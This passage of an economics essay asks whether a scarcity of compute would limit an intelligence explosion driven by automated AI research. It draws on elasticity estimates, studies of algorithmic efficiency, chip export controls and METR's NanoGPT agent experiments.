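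Suppose, for example, that compute has grown 10,000-fold relative to labour, that σ has been 0.7 throughout, and that the two inputs now account for equal shares of research costs. Compute's share would then have started at 98 percent and fallen to 50 percent.

Davidson found the argument compelling against the simple version of the model, and said it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. He thought it was weaker if the relevant input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The number of such experiments has probably not risen in a decade, and may have fallen, because the largest runs have grown at least as fast as laboratories' total compute. Cognitive labour has perhaps grown tenfold, after allowing for duplicated effort. At a ρ of −0.4, that much growth would make experiments scarcer without making extra researchers useless, which seems to match what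 laboratories report.

The critic also imagined a company whose researchers think ten times more slowly than OpenAI's and are no better than its median employee. Such a company would surely make much slower progress, and the critic thought it would be an odd coincidence if slower thinking did so much harm when faster thinking did almost no good. Davidson considered this probably the best argument against his revised version, though a defender could reply that the slow company would have more chips than it could use.

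Directed technical change could also explain the past decade. Hassler and colleagues found that American firms could hardly save fuel within a year, yet fuel's share of costs stayed modest over decades because technology adjusted. AI researchers may likewise have found new uses for compute as it became plentiful. In that case, σ could be low for any given set of methods even though the input ratio changed a lot. The historical record is therefore evidence against a σ that is low and that invention can't change. It is less reassuring about a sudden 1,000-fold change, which would leave much less time to adjust.

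### Finding compute-saving methods takes compute

Acemoglu's main results hold when all kinds of research use inputs in the same proportions, which is doubtful here because researchers have to run a new training method to find out whether it saves compute. In the extreme case, compute-augmenting inventions need only compute and labour-augmenting inventions need only thinking. With no state dependence, compute-augmenting technology would then fall a thousandfold relative to labour-augmenting technology, and if σ were below 1, the compute shortage would get worse.

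Real research is a mixture, so it matters how large the tests must be. Henry Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly describes methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run as a compute bottleneck for automated research.

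Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula. Let T be training compute, A the quality of algorithms and C the capability of the resulting AI. The usual assumption is that C = A × T, so better algorithms always help. If large-scale methods are the only ones left to find, the formula might instead be

C = min(A, T) × T.

When T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing, because the laboratory lacks the compute to benefit from better algorithms. Capability cannot exceed T², however many researchers the laboratory has.

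Cunningham and colleagues offer a different reading of the same history, based on directed technical change. Researchers may have favoured large-scale methods because compute was growing. People with little compute would have had no incentive to look for such methods and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Rapid self-improvement might then still be possible.

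This is Hicks's argument with the prices reversed, since cheap compute would have led researchers to invent methods that use a lot of it. Testing would also be less of a problem, because methods meant for small runs can be tested on small runs. But Cunningham and colleagues present the idea as a possibility, and they say their model does not yet include directed technical change. Large-scale methods might have dominated because they work better, which would be an autonomous bias that a shortage of chips would not reverse.

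Some forecasts assume an answer to this question. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only explosion, so the paper's forecasts can't count as evidence against one.

In a small experiment, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human researchers diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, and later systems may do better. Still, the experiment suggests that a thousand copies of today's agents would not produce a thousand times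 as much useful research.

### One algorithm can save on both inputs

The models also treat compute and cognitive labour as separate inputs, each with its own inventions. But AI researchers are programs that run on chips. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can get a 1,000-fold increase in cognitive labour only by finding algorithms that do more thinking per chip, or by taking chips away from other work. Such algorithms save compute in the everyday sense, although in the model they count as augmenting labour. So the thought experiment already assumes some success in inventing compute-saving methods, which is what it is meant to test.

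*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) models AI researchers who share a fixed stock of computing power. More efficient algorithms have the same effect as adding researchers. Without them, automating more research tasks only spreads the same chips over more work. On Tadepalli's central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed for a self-sustaining acceleration, or intelligence explosion. The estimate is uncertain enough to allow either outcome. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't show whether that need would slow the AI researchers.

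An algorithm that lets automated researchers run on less compute may also reduce the compute needed for experiments. Davidson argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback from better AI to faster AI research could overcome diminishing returns.

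An invention that augments both inputs equally is Hicks-neutral. It leaves compute just as scarce relative to labour but still speeds up research. At σ = 0.5, a laboratory that has reached its ceiling of twice the original pace could reach 4 times the original pace after an invention that doubles the efficiency of both inputs, and 8 times after a second. These gains would not require scarcity to redirect anyone's work. If most useful inventions are like this, it matters less than it seemed whether scarcity redirects research, which is the question studied with models of directed technical change.

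The sceptic can reply that experiments on models of a given capability soon stop being informative. If a useful experiment has to take up 1 percent of a laboratory's compute, the laboratory can run only 100 at once, however efficient its algorithms become. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. He adds that the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This suggests that such experiments were not the main limit. But the size of the experiments and the number of people working on them both grew in those years, so progress might still slow once they stop growing.

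AI researchers and experiments also compete for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A laboratory with more AI labour than it can use could move chips back to experiments. Suppose it starts with half of its chips on each, σ is 0.5, and AI researchers become vastly more efficient. If the division of chips stays fixed, the pace of research can at most double. If the laboratory can move nearly all its chips to experiments, the ceiling rises to 4 times the original pace, but this substitution can happen only once.

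### A laboratory has no internal market for inventions

In Acemoglu's model, a shortage influences inventors by changing the profit on the machines they sell. But inside an AI laboratory, managers decide what everyone works on, and a team that finds a way to train models with less compute doesn't sell it to other teams.

A manager can still respond to scarcity by asking how much faster research would go with one more chip, which economists call the chip's shadow price. Suppose the laboratory can divide a fixed total of improvement between the two technologies, so that A_Z + A_L is constant, and picks the division that gives the fastest progress. It does best where a little more of either technology would add equally to the pace, which means that

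A_Z/A_L = (Z/L)^(σ−1).

When δ is zero, the planner chooses the same ratio of compute-augmenting to labour-augmenting technology as the market in Acemoglu's model. With 1,000 times as much labour and σ at 0.5, both raise that ratio 32-fold. The lack of a market therefore doesn't change the predicted direction of technical change.

A laboratory may respond to scarce compute better than a market would, because it receives the full internal benefit of its inventions, unlike the monopolist in Acemoglu's example. But its managers have to estimate the shadow price of compute themselves. If they hand out chips by quota, each team has good reason to get more from its allotment but little reason to give back what it doesn't need.

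The envelope result for competitive farms also applies to laboratories. A laboratory that already uses the best methods it knows gains little by shifting slightly among them in response to scarcity, so large gains have to come from methods it hasn't yet discovered.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much a single laboratory gains from better AI when its budget is fixed and its research tasks are complements. In the short run, a 1 percent improvement in its machines speeds up progress by 1 percent times the machines' share of research spending, or 0.4 percent if machines take 40 percent of the budget. That share shrinks as the machines improve, because the laboratory spends less on the tasks they do. A planner who followed these shares would turn to the remaining bottlenecks, much as Kennedy's firms did. But this laboratory buys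 machines and labour at given market prices. When the number of chips is fixed, a planner has to use shadow prices, and spending shares based on market prices may be a poor guide to where improvement is most valuable.

### Fast thinking does not shorten experiments

Abundant AI researchers could think much faster than people do, but they would still have to wait for their experiments to run. Suppose a team spends two days planning each experiment and five days running it. If planning becomes 1,000 times faster, the cycle shrinks from seven days to just over five, and the team completes only 1.4 times as many experiments in the same period.

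The laboratory could shorten the cycle by putting more chips on each experiment. If it runs ten five-day experiments side by side, it could instead run them one after another on all its chips, and each would take half a day if the work divides perfectly. It would still complete ten experiments in five days, but the researchers could use each result to design the next experiment. Human teams would gain less because they need time to interpret results. AI researchers might save a good deal of compute, since they could drop a line of work as soon as it failed. In practice the work does not divide perfectly, because the steps of a training run must happen in order and the chips must exchange results between steps.

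This limits how literally we can take Davidson's suggestion that AI researchers could reorganise research in days or weeks. If they need 20 successive rounds of experiments to find methods that suit the new mix of inputs, and each round takes five days, the search will take at least 100 days however fast they think. If one-day experiments are informative enough, it could take less than three weeks. Even 100 days is short compared with the decades over which Americans learned to use less fuel, so slow experiments seem more likely to delay an acceleration than to prevent one.

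## What the record of AI research shows about saving compute

Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate σ between research compute and cognitive labour at leading AI companies empirically. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wanted to do. If K is research compute, H the number of staff, w their pay and r the rental price of compute, this implies

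ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r).

In a second version, researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. As those models grow, each experiment takes more compute. Whitfill and Wu measured how many such experiments a company could run by dividing its research compute by T, the compute it spent on training models. This adds a term to the equation:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T.

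The two versions give opposite answers.

| Data or method | σ, compute and labour | σ, near-frontier experiments and labour |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to predict relative prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

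An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that compute and labour are strong substitutes in the first version, and that experiments and labour are almost perfect complements in the second.

Both results come from the same spending data. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which happens when σ is above 1. Near-frontier experiments, however, became more expensive relative to staff, because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. If experiments are the relevant input, their share of spending rose as their relative price rose, which happens when σ is below 1.

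In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, software alone can produce an intelligence explosion only if each algorithmic improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. A fixed staff of human researchers could then eventually produce an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

### Why the two estimates don't settle σ

Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research compute. A press report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, with 90 percent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time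 could.

The assumption is especially awkward for the second version, because that version holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. If experiments and labour were perfect complements, a company with a constant number of experiments would have no use for more researchers. Yet in the headcount figures that Whitfill and Wu used, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024. Either the number of experiments grew, σ is not close to zero, or something outside the equation changed.

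The other data are rough too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu took pay figures from financial statements where they could, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each company was using.

They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but that isn't quite right for the last row of the table, where calculating compute prices differently lowers the estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89. The new estimate is close enough to 1 that the true value could be on either side.

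The equation also leaves out technology, so it has the same identification problem as the estimates for fossil fuel. If A_K and A_H are compute-augmenting and labour-augmenting technology, the first version should read

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) × ln(A_K/A_H).

Suppose pay rises 10-fold relative to the price of compute, and compute per person rises 100-fold. If technology augmented both inputs equally, σ is 2. If A_K/A_H also rose 10-fold, σ is 1.5. If A_K/A_H fell to a thousandth of its old level, σ is 0.5. All three values of σ fit the same accounts, although the last requires an enormous improvement in labour-augmenting technology.

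A decade also gives researchers time to change their methods, so 2.58 may be closer to a long-run elasticity. In Acemoglu's model with δ at zero, a σ of 1.61 with existing methods would rise to 2.58 once invention had responded. If σ is below 1, the long-run elasticity in that model also stays below 1. The first version is therefore evidence against a σ below 1, if the relevant input is compute.

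Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt the first version of the equation. If it were correctly specified, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. However, the first version has better data. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair.

### How much compute algorithms have saved

Algorithms have improved a great deal, whatever the value of σ. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

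Training time can fall by more than the number of calculations, because software can also get more calculations per second out of the same chip. METR (2026) cites an estimate by Whitfill that training time on fixed hardware fell 707-fold, and one by Hans Gundlach that cost fell about 75-fold. On both estimates, the calculations needed fell by a factor of only about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. Whitfill's figure is larger partly because it includes the gain in calculations per second. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips benefits both from needing fewer calculations and from doing them faster.

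These savings don't show that scarcity induced them, because compute became more plentiful in the same years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, which is about 280-fold over four years. Compute also became cheaper relative to researchers.

Companies can have good reasons to save an input that is getting cheaper. AI companies spend a lot on compute, which is reason enough in Binswanger's model. Acemoglu's model predicts compute-augmenting inventions as compute gets cheaper, if σ is above 1. Scientific advances may also have made better training methods easy to find.

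The 700-fold figure also isn't enough to determine the bias of technical change, because it measures only compute-augmenting technology. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much researchers' thinking has been augmented by better methods. If compute-augmenting technology improved faster than the technology that augments researchers' thinking, the new algorithms would be compute-using at a σ of 2.58.

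### Savings that appear only at large scale

Many estimates treat better algorithms as a single multiplier, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the single-multiplier assumption and tried to find out where that gain came from.

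In one study, researchers removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7. Even with published estimates for untested improvements included, the total efficiency gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

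They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. The most important comparison was between the older LSTM network and the transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that underlies today's language models. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. When the results are extrapolated to the compute available in 2023, the switch to an early form of transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounts for a further 3.7-fold gain.

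With smaller improvements included, the total gain is about 3,360-fold at 2023 scale. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of that gain, measured in logarithms. For a small training run, the total could be as little as 20-fold.

The evidence that gains depend on scale is stronger than the evidence for the exact figures. The largest models in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figure is extrapolated from much smaller models. The total is also smaller than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, perhaps because the experiments missed the effects of better data or other improvements.

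Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress considerably, partly because the methods that work best at large scale may look unimpressive in small tests. But if researchers neglected small-scale methods because compute was growing, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, they should find some small-scale savings once there is a reward for doing so.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers a partial test. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

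METR classified each record by the origin of its main idea. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapted ideas multiplied the speed by a further 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by a further 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, invention accounts for only about 14 percent of the gain. A researcher made these judgements with help from an AI system, so the exact split is uncertain, but much of the improvement came from adopting existing methods.

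Only one of the contest's first 20 records introduced a new idea, compared with a third of later ones. That idea was Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training, which the developers of two much larger Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later used. So a reward for saving compute on small models can produce methods that also work on large ones. We can't tell from the contest how much of this research people would have done without it.

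### Chip export controls

The nearest thing to a natural experiment began in October 2022, when the US government restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes further restrictions in 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia developed for the Chinese market to comply with the 2022 rules.

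The H800 had limited bandwidth, the rate at which it could move data. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand of these chips and compensated by improving how it divided the work of training among them. This fits Hicks well, because DeepSeek's engineers worked on the feature that was scarce. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues more broadly that the controls directly led Chinese companies to develop training methods that use compute very efficiently.

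DeepSeek's best-known figure comes from its paper on V3, which reports 2.788 million chip-hours of training, at a cost of about $5.6 million if each hour is priced at $2. Gregory Allen pointed out in testimony to Congress that this covers only the final successful training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. The figure is therefore weak evidence of whether DeepSeek had learned to do research with less compute.

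Companies with better access to chips were also saving compute. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) cites Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4 as examples, and treats efficiency gains as a normal part of AI development. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a laboratory that matches a rival's model 18 months later needs about a fifth as much compute, even if scarcity has no effect on its research. To attribute savings to the export controls, an economist would have to show that Chinese laboratories improved faster than this trend, or in a different direction.

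It is also hard to say how scarce compute was. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that Chinese companies stockpiled chips and rented computing power through the cloud, and Brookings describes a robust black market. US export controls also left gaps and kept changing. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* points out that China kept access to Nvidia's H20, a chip suited to running trained models. By the time Tang and Tran published *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the US government had decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200.

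Knowledge crossed borders more easily than chips did, so Chinese researchers could read foreign papers and use methods such as Muon without having invented them. Any laboratory can also save compute by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. This relies on the compute that another laboratory has already used to train the stronger model.

Scarcity can also reduce the total amount of research. RAND warns that scarce compute may encourage efficiency but also limits what a laboratory can do. Hampton (2025) argues in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* that a shortage may make innovation harder, because researchers need compute to test and implement new algorithms. As with scarce labour, research could turn towards saving the scarce input while slowing down overall.

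*Mutually Assured Deregulation* also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But a chip company may be trying to replace foreign suppliers, which would increase the supply of compute and need not lead to algorithms that use less of it. The study may support the broad claim that restrictions encourage research, but it is poor evidence about AI laboratories.

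There still seems to be no convincing causal study of how the controls affected AI algorithms. Such a study could compare Chinese laboratories that had large stockpiles of chips with similar ones that did not, to see whether the latter turned more towards compute-saving methods. Whitfill and Wu's data don't allow this comparison, since DeepSeek is their only Chinese company and appears for just two years. For now, DeepSeek's case shows that engineers can work around a specific shortage, but not how much compute-saving invention the shortage caused.

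### AI systems that save compute

AI systems already help with this kind of work. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent built on language models, had found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its models could speed up a piece of training code about 3-fold in May 2025 and about 52-fold by April 2026. Both companies were reporting on their own systems.

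The two figures are not comparable, because the 1 percent came from software that Google's engineers already had strong reasons to optimise, while a 52-fold gain is possible only if the starting code is slow. Anthropic's test also seems to be small. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes it as an internal evaluation that involves optimising a model on ordinary processors, without the specialised chips that laboratories use for large models.

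A large efficiency gain in one part of training can have a much smaller effect on the total compute used. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute, and an AI system makes one of them 52 times as efficient. The total falls by 49 percent, and further improvement to that process could never reduce it by more than 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI systems to cause temporary growth spurts, with fast progress on the easier parts until the others become the bottleneck. Some parts, like pumps, also have a limit on how efficient they can become.

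The NanoGPT speedrun allows a more direct comparison between AI systems and people. Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a human contributor. METR judged these contributions fairly shallow, though not clearly shallower than recent human ones. One system, Station, found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. The teams did not disclose how much compute their systems used, so the systems could have used more compute finding the improvements than the new code has saved.

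METR (2026) did account for cost in its own NanoGPT test. It ran AI agents six times from the contest's 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and their progress soon stalled. METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, for each further 1 percent improvement. It then calculated the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than agents.

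The estimates ranged from zero to $3,000. At the top of that range, an agent had made an improvement of about 1.2 percent, the same as $3,000 would buy from people. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR rechecked them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and newer models may do better. METR's estimate of the cost of human work is very uncertain, and the test did not cover people and agents working together.

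Experiments made up around 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. The agents had continuous access to four machines with H100 chips, and METR thinks they ran many experiments inefficiently. We would expect researchers with plentiful compute to use it freely, but METR did not vary the supply, so the test can't show whether scarcity would have made the agents more economical.

Their results also come from a problem where solutions are unusually easy to check. A training run takes less than two minutes, though METR has to average many runs because the times vary. A laboratory may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before it knows whether a method meant for the largest models works. AI systems may therefore find savings first in work that takes little time and compute to test, such as making finished models run faster.

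An experiment inside a laboratory could test Hicks's claim more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring σ by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, using AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. If the laboratory also recorded which methods each team tried to develop, it could see whether teams with less compute put more of their effort into saving compute.
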